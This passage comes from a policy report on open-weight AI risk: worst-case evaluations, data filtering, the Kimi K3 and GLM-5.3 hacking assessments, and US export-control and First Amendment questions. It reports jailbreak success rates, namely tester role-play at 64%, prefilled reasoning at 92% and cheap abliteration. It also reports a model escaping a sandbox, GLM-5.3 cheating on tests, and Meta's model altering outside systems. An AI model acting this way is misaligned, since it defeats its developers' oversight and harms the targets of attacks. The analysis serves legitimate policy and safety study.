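METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can see that the modified model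 generally scored below o3, but without those thresholds they can't tell how close it came to High.

OpenAI rated the modified model below High, then released the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025, and said the study had contributed to the decision to release them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

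That comparison is now out of date, since all three open-weight rivals have stronger successors. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months, so a developer would no longer learn much from finding that a model scores below o3. Hacking ability has improved especially fast. In OpenAI's study, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a different simulated network, using a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically got about a third of the way through on its own.

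### How the baseline changes the verdict

Marginal risk is relative to what already exists, so the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions closed models and other technologies as possible comparisons. Suppose the modified Calder-1 scores 63 for hacking, and its developer could compare that with any of the following invented scores.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Calder-1's difference | Apparent verdict |
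|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, with its safeguards removed | 75 | −12 | Safe, since a stronger model exists |
| Best closed model, as attackers can actually use it | 40 | +23 | Unsafe |
| Best open-weight model, after similar modification | 61 | +2 | Safe, since little changes |
| Best open-weight model, as shipped | 50 | +13 | Unsafe, but the comparison is unfair |
| The same attackers without AI | 20 | +43 | Unsafe |

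The first two rows describe the same closed model. If its safeguards keep most of its ability from criminals, that model's full ability is a weak justification for publishing Calder-1. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. If attackers could actually get less than that from o3, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggested. But OpenAI had also already judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model was probably below High too, whether or not attackers could use o3.

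The best existing open-weight model is the fairest baseline for measuring how much danger a new release would add, provided that the testers modify both models. This comparison doesn't establish whether the total danger is acceptable, so Wallace and colleagues also wanted developers to consider absolute risk. A small difference in score may matter a great deal if it comes from the one step that had been stopping attackers.

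Comparing a model with no AI at all is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how much its overall danger has grown. It also fits OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help that they wouldn't otherwise have. But it would count abilities that criminals could already download as dangers added by Calder-1. A developer should choose its baselines before it sees the scores, because it could probably find one to justify either releasing the model or withholding it.

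### What makes safeguards last

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a safeguard would last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program searched the training documents for terms connected with dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and restored those that seemed harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

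The team then tested the models on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They remained largely ignorant of the biology after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards added after training had typically failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

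The filtered models also didn't gain the missing biology knowledge from further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training quickly undid a leading safeguard that doesn't rely on filtering. This difference would matter to a firm like the one in Lyon, which accidentally damaged Calder-1's refusals. Training on maintenance records could weaken a model's refusals, but it couldn't teach the model biology that the records don't contain.

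A determined attacker is harder to stop. The longest retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that more retraining would cost little. They think good training data may be the main obstacle, because the harmless research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would hold attackers back for long.

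Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. One additional safeguard reduced this effect, but no defence in the study withstood supplied information combined with further training. This failure matters less if the passage is easy to find, because the attacker could read it too. But a model might still help a novice find and combine many difficult papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether a large model that lacks specialist knowledge but has a search tool can match a knowledgeable one on complex tasks.

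It is also unclear how well the result applies to larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size and were tested only on factual knowledge. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. That doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may still learn most of the subject from half of a very large dataset.

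By November 2026, Tse and colleagues had ranked filtering training data among the most durable defences, citing several studies with similar results. They caution that researchers still can't say which training content produces which abilities. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text.

### The open problems that matter most for release

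Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. Four of them seem most important when a developer is deciding whether to publish:

- **Which modifications to test.** Researchers have mostly studied further training, but merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards.
- **How to find the strongest attacks.** Trying every combination of data, method and settings would be far too expensive.
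- **Whether filtering can work for hacking.** *Deep Ignorance* tested it only for biology.
- **How to stop a model using dangerous information that someone supplies.** Existing defences don't survive tampering.

The first two problems affect how far a developer can trust a passed test, and the other two affect whether it can make a dangerous model safe enough to publish or has to keep the weights private. Better ways to trace derivatives would mostly help after release. Encrypted models that outsiders can run only with the developer's help might eventually allow more cautious staged releases, but current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has trillions.

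Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six families described some filtering or selection of training data for safety, but only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of a modified model. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

### Fitting the test to the release

A university that publishes a small translation model shouldn't have to test what an attacker with a million dollars could do with it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and report checking 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all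 four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing, with an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Most open-weight models would fall into the last group. The scale could be too lenient, however, for a model that trails the best closed models by a few months but is still very good at hacking.

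Regulators use "proportional" in another sense, to mean that a test yields enough information to justify its burden on the company. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record the effectiveness and burden of each test, so that regulators can choose the less burdensome of two equally informative ones. By that standard, an ordinary refusal test imposes little burden but can't replace a worst-case evaluation of a powerful open-weight model, because the two measure different things.

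Testers also need to say which attacker they are imitating. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that they describe the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan in advance. Fixing the description beforehand would stop a developer from deciding, after a bad result, that no real attacker could have done the same.

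For open-weight models, a single profile may not be enough. The extortionist in the Calder case had little skill or money but used a model that somebody more capable had already modified. Calder would need one profile for the person who changes the weights and another for the person who uses them. The gpt-oss study left a similar gap. METR notes that the study's assumptions did not cover a biology company extensively retraining the model and publishing the result for others to use.

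### What a passed test can prove

When a model passes a worst-case evaluation, a regulator can fairly conclude that it stayed below a stated level on the tasks tested after being modified in specific ways on a specific budget. In a negligence case, such an evaluation would also be better evidence of care than Calder's ordinary test.

Neither a regulator nor a court could conclude that the model was safe. Suppose a modified model fails in all 20 of its attempts to break into a simulated clinic. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time:

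(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05.

The test therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate that high. At that rate, a criminal who tried ten similar clinics would have about a 78% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. More test attempts would narrow the uncertainty but wouldn't show what a better-trained version could do.

A test is more informative when it finds a danger than when it finds none. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. Even if a modified Calder-1 had broken into the simulated clinic, Calder might have argued in court that its testers were far more capable than any likely criminal. The court would therefore need to know what kind of attacker the testers had imitated.

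A regulator that knows only that a model passed can't tell whether the company set a demanding threshold or moved it after seeing the score. It would need the threshold, the date the company set it, and the results with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for reporting both sets of results. For an open-weight model, the results without safeguards matter more.

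*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passes an evaluation can be modified into versions that would fail it, and nobody is required to test those versions before use. This objection is strongest against tests of the model as shipped. A good worst-case evaluation covers many possible derivatives, and it probably would have covered Calder-Ops, which took very little training to make. It wouldn't cover a version that somebody improved with far more money or with methods invented later.

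Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its developer materially changes its training, the tools it can use or the release method. If the weights are already public, a new test is useful only for warning people about the danger.

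## Two releases of 2026: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies published the weights of models that were unusually good at hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on schedule, although British and American testers had just reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks because it considered the model risky, then released them.

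| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 as a hosted service |
| 23 July | British and American government testers publish a joint assessment of K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives selected security partners access |
| Around the end of August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights, after opening hosted access |
| 17 September | American government testers publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 |
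| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own analysis of GLM-5.3 |

### Kimi K3: a test four days before the weights

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 while it was publicly available only through hosted services. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

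The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in which GLM-5.2 had typically got about a third of the way. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

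K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The network also had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* rightly notes that the result doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real companies. However, the assessment describes no attempt to fine-tune K3 for hacking, so K3's scores are best read as a lower bound on its hacking ability.

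The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public have those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exploits or network attacks. K3 was less capable than the best closed models in the test, but it may still have been more useful to a criminal whom those models would have refused.

Moonshot released K3's files on schedule. They took up 1.56 terabytes, and Willison found seven providers already offering the model that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. TechNode had reported that Moonshot would publish a technical report on K3's architecture, training and evaluations. Moonshot's view of the hacking risk is much less clear. Park (2026) says in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that the company did not respond to questions about the assessment, but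 the article is weak evidence because it appears to be machine-written and misstates K3's licence.

### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights two weeks later

Z.ai was more open about the danger. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

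Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists hacking as an "emergent" capability that developed "faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks specifically to make it better at finding flaws, so "emergent" is a slightly odd description, though the speed may have been a surprise.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Z.ai reports ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for K3. Its figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 match the government testers' results, which makes its figure for GLM-5.3 easier to believe. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 only tied with K3 on a general index of ability. A regulator watching general scores, or waiting for a large new base model, could easily have missed the gain in cybersecurity ability.

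GLM-5.3 was still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compare the results Z.ai gave for GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at identifying and confirming flaws, at 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. In a timed test of 869 attack-development tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

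According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights that users download. The same article quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia has since collaborated with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the claim is modest.

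The GLM-5.3 model card reports many hacking scores but no results from the safety tests that caused the delay. People who downloaded the model therefore couldn't learn from the card how often it refused to attack software.

### Anthropic's evidence

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, after the weights were out. It called the model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking and put it about four months behind the best American models. Twelve days later, Anthropic argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people.

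Their main comparison was with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic had announced it in April and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the hosting company Donweb, sets out Anthropic's figures:

- On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone could explain a gap that small.
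- On 100 tasks from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 never did.
- With less than an hour of an expert's attention over one day, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

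GLM-5.3 therefore seems close to the Mythos of April and well behind the Mythos of June, which fits CAISI's estimate of four months.

Some attacks were also cheap. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, says that a reliable attack on Chrome cost $20.40 at Z.ai's hosted prices. Anthropic produced the attack with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper variant. Blanco adds that the flaw was already public, so the figure shows how quickly users need to install patches rather than the cost of discovering a new flaw.

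The other half of Anthropic's case concerns safeguards. Pretending to be a security tester on an exercise got past them 64% of the time, and writing the start of the model's private reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. "Abliteration", which edits the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, worked every time. The editing took Anthropic's team about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost around $4,400. Refusals on one standard test fell from over 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. For comparison, OpenAI, in its study of gpt-oss, had assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

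Fasano and colleagues say these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison is fair for the deceptive prompt. It is less informative for abliteration because outsiders can't edit Claude's weights, so any open-weight model would be at a disadvantage. The safeguard tests measured whether GLM-5.3 complied with requests, without running the code it produced. The quality of its help was measured in the exploit tests.

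### The replies and the interests behind them

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see downloadable ones as dangerous. Z.ai sells hosted access to GLM-5.3 and launched it alongside a service that scans code for flaws, so a reputation for hacking skill is good advertising. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) presents the dispute as one between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, who wants America to develop more open models and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them.

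Others found much the same as Anthropic, so its interest in the outcome is a poor reason to dismiss its measurements. CAISI doesn't sell models, although it belongs to a government that is competing with China. The security company Irregular reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is the headline finding of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cheating can inflate a model's scores, but Z.ai says that in its hacking tests it limited internet access and removed files that could have given answers away.

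The replies mostly accept that GLM-5.3 is capable but dispute how much harm will follow. One reply is that defenders gain too, which Fasano and colleagues concede. Guillermo Rauch, whose website-hosting company Vercel would save money if he is right, said his engineers had tried GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that its low cost should make it "a boon for defensive security work".

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the most direct challenge on 6 October. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had since made similar ability available to everyone, and that more than a month later there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In his view, a leak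 would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

This is a good argument against predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker one against Anthropic's actual claim that attackers now had more ability. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to work out which tool they used.

Lambert (2026) was less confident by the end of the month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be too mild a word for the expensive and turbulent period he expects. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

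### What people have done with the models

All the attacks described so far took place in tests, and there is much less evidence of real misuse. Blanco, relying mainly on Lambert, found that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

Later that month, announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab, surged in what some people called "Black October". Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert treats the surge as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he doesn't connect any of these events to GLM-5.3 or K3. More announced flaws can also mean that defenders are searching harder.

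People have removed GLM-5.3's safeguards. By 4 September, according to jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026), an organisation called DeAlignAI had posted a version of GLM-5.3-Flash that it said refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. The author estimates that the hardware to run Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, which weakens the argument that the strongest open-weight models are too expensive for ordinary criminals to run. But posting an altered model is preparation for misuse at most, and some people download such models for legitimate security work.

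The known K3 incident seems to be an accident. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, links to a report that K3 escaped from a sandbox. The best-documented real use of either model family is defensive. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in July to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents.

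Lambert also observed that, based on public information, most known attacks that used AI involved closed models, not open ones. This is probably true, but closed developers have usage records and publish reports on the abuse they find, while nobody has such records for a model running on a user's own computer. If the extortionist in the Calder case had used GLM-5.3 through a chat site that kept no logs, the attack would not appear in anyone's count of AI-assisted attacks.

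### Whether any of the instruments mattered

Acceptable-use terms seem to have made no difference to either release. K3's licence requires lawful use, but its detailed conditions concern money. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the model's licence requires only very large companies to seek permission, and that Flash is under the plain MIT licence, so DeAlignAI did not need permission to alter Flash and share the result.

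Neither company has publicly cited liability as a reason for its release decision. In an American negligence case, Z.ai's delay would help it argue that it took reasonable care, but its announcement would help a victim argue that the attack was foreseeable, because it warned of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot would also have trouble arguing that an attack was unforeseeable, since two governments had published their findings before it released the weights. In either case, a victim would still have to trace the attack to the model and collect damages from a company in China.

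GLM-5.3 came closest to being released under a capability threshold, since Z.ai delayed the weights because of what the model could do. However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, whereas a threshold would have made release depend on test results. Two weeks of strengthening refusals could also do little to protect the model against a $4,400 edit. The delay was more useful as a head start for Z.ai's security partners, though Anthropic gave its own partners months. Even keeping GLM-5.3 closed might have given defenders only about two months, because Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

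Moonshot doesn't appear to have announced any threshold for K3, and another company's threshold might not have stopped the release. K3 got through a simulated network once, but Meta's test for high risk also requires a model to avoid setting off alarms, which the simulation didn't penalise. Successive releases also raised the open-weight record on ExploitBench from 24% to 32% and then to 54% between June and August. Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a cumulative rise like this.

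No disclosure duty visibly changed either release timetable. California's compute threshold excludes nearly all open-weight models, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after K3's weights were public. Governments chose to test both models and publish the results, but the timing limited their use. Defenders had four days' notice of the findings on K3, and CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 more than a week after the model became available to download.

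## Government limits on publishing and using open weights

American and British officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but neither government could order a company in Beijing to keep the weights private. Public debate often confuses four kinds of government limit, which differ in what they can stop.

| Limit | What it does | Whom an American version can reach | Whom it misses |
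|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on publishing | Forbids the release of a model's weights | Developers and download sites under American jurisdiction | Foreign developers, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Review before publication | Gives officials time to test a model first | Developers that must comply or want the government's goodwill | Foreign developers, and people who modify the model later |
| Export control | Requires a licence to send technology abroad or give it to foreigners | American developers, chip makers and cloud companies | Misuse at home, and models made abroad |
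| Bar on use | Forbids certain organisations from running certain models | Public agencies, their contractors and regulated industries | Everyone else, including criminals |

In the Calder case, a review before publication might have revealed how well Calder-1 could hack once someone removed its refusals. An export control could have kept the model from the firm in Lyon, which had no harmful intent, but not from an extortionist in Ohio. Barring federal agencies from using the model would have made no difference to the clinic.

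### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The United States has no general ban on publishing model weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights, a consultation that Rozenshtein (2024) describes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. That July the agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions. It didn't rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

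The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told agencies to create a supportive environment for them and let developers decide whether to publish them. As the Centre for Future Generations notes, the US government had come to see advanced open-weight models as having geostrategic value, since countries that build on American models are less likely to depend on Chinese ones.

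The government became more cautious in 2026, but mainly about closed models. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review in which officials could examine powerful models up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *License to model* (2026), doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, because the government can threaten a company with export controls. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a de facto licensing system.

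The White House showed companies the details of the framework on 4 August. According to Axios, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The text is still secret. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to an account of a lawsuit in which the government withheld all 60 pages of relevant records it found, including the seven-page framework.

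Every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights. If the framework exempts models based on the developer's plans, a company could avoid review by planning an open release, which is the riskier kind. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously.

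The government may still widen the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report drawing on American media, says that open-weight models exempt at first might need review after a jump in capability. The administration appeared not to have announced any such change by early December, but the framework's text is secret, so outsiders might not hear of one.

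### The unfinished policy on Chinese models

A voluntary review was unlikely to affect Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek the White House's goodwill. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists other measures the administration had considered, including, in 2025, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The administration had not issued the order as of August 2026. It would have come closer than any other federal policy to a liability rule for open weights, and it would have applied to hosts rather than to developers abroad.

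Officials also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply. Axios says this would effectively cut off American access to their models, but Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and Anthropic still obtained and edited the weights.

After officials suggested that controls on Chinese open models were coming, the chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led an industry campaign against restrictions, according to MacCarthy. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models as a class but "overshot its mark" by winning them an exemption from safety review. CNAS (2026), a Washington research group, notes that an industry letter of 27 July on open weights did not mention China. CNAS opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring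 their risks.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). This restricts use, and it is the easiest of the four limits to enforce because the government is deciding what software its own staff may run.

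### Why export controls fit published weights badly

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. They work best on things that someone can withhold.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July. It is legally doubtful whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that question. But the order had an immediate effect because Anthropic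 hosted the models and still controlled them.

Nobody could switch off Kimi K3 in the same way, and the export regulations would be hard to apply to it. The regulations generally don't cover published technology or software, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. The Biden administration kept to this principle when it wrote the first American export rule for model weights in January 2025. The rule covered certain closed models and excluded any model whose weights were public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A developer could also have avoided the rule by publishing its weights, which would have made them available to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from.

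The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally dropped it in November 2026 and confirmed that the government had never enforced it.

The exclusion for published material is in the Commerce Department's own regulations, so the department could narrow it. It has already done this for computer files that a machine can use to make a gun, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. An article in Just Security argues that if the department did the same for weights, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access. It adds that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

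Khawam thinks export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". One obvious candidate is the period before publication, when a single company holds the weights and the government can order it not to release them. An export control applied then would be a ban on publishing, and it would bind only developers that American law can reach.

Governments can also restrict access to computing power. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China. Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips abroad when they couldn't buy them. The rule could slow the training of Moonshot's next model and make Moonshot's hosted service more expensive to run, but it can't affect weights that are already public.

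### Whether weights are speech

If Congress required American developers to get permission before publishing weights, somebody would challenge the law under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning orders or licensing schemes that stop speech before it reaches anyone. If weights are fully protected speech, the government would probably need a compelling reason for the law and would have to restrict no more speech than necessary. If weights aren't speech at all, the government would need little more than a rational reason for the law.

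The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting a program on the internet as an export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

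Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't read them to learn the developer's views. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

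An opposing article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and they model expressive activity. It accepts that this is contestable. On its view, lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but their rules would have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that when ChatGPT names the best Beatle, nobody at OpenAI is expressing an opinion, so it is hard to see the answer as one person communicating with another. But the article does not say that weights have no First Amendment protection.

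Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a general-purpose model trained on most of the web, because an automatic process chose the numbers. There is a similar reason to doubt that weights have copyright. The argument is less convincing for a small model that somebody trained to express a political view, or for weights that a scientist publishes so that colleagues can study them. Despite their doubts about weights, Mark and Scher still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A legislature that restricts open release therefore can't count on winning in court.

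Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. A law with those protections would be more likely to survive if a court decided that weights were speech.

The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to ban a film, and prove there that the law allows the ban. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence just because they dislike the applicant.

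Suppose a licensing agency had 30 days to review Calder's next model. Under these rules, it could block publication only by going to a judge within that time and showing why the model was too dangerous. If it missed the deadline, Calder could publish. This default is sensible for films, which do little harm if they reach cinemas before the censor has finished, but it is much riskier for weights, because nobody could recall them if the agency found the danger on day 31. A legislature could allow a longer review for the few models that score above a stated threshold, but a longer delay would be harder to defend in court.

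The August framework would do badly by this standard if it were compulsory, because its text is secret and its terms are undefined. But it is voluntary, so a company would have difficulty challenging it.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months on it, with three companies as case studies. The report has five main findings:

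- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on those terms.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models, partly through fraudulent accounts.
- China is deliberately using open weights to make other countries dependent on its technology.
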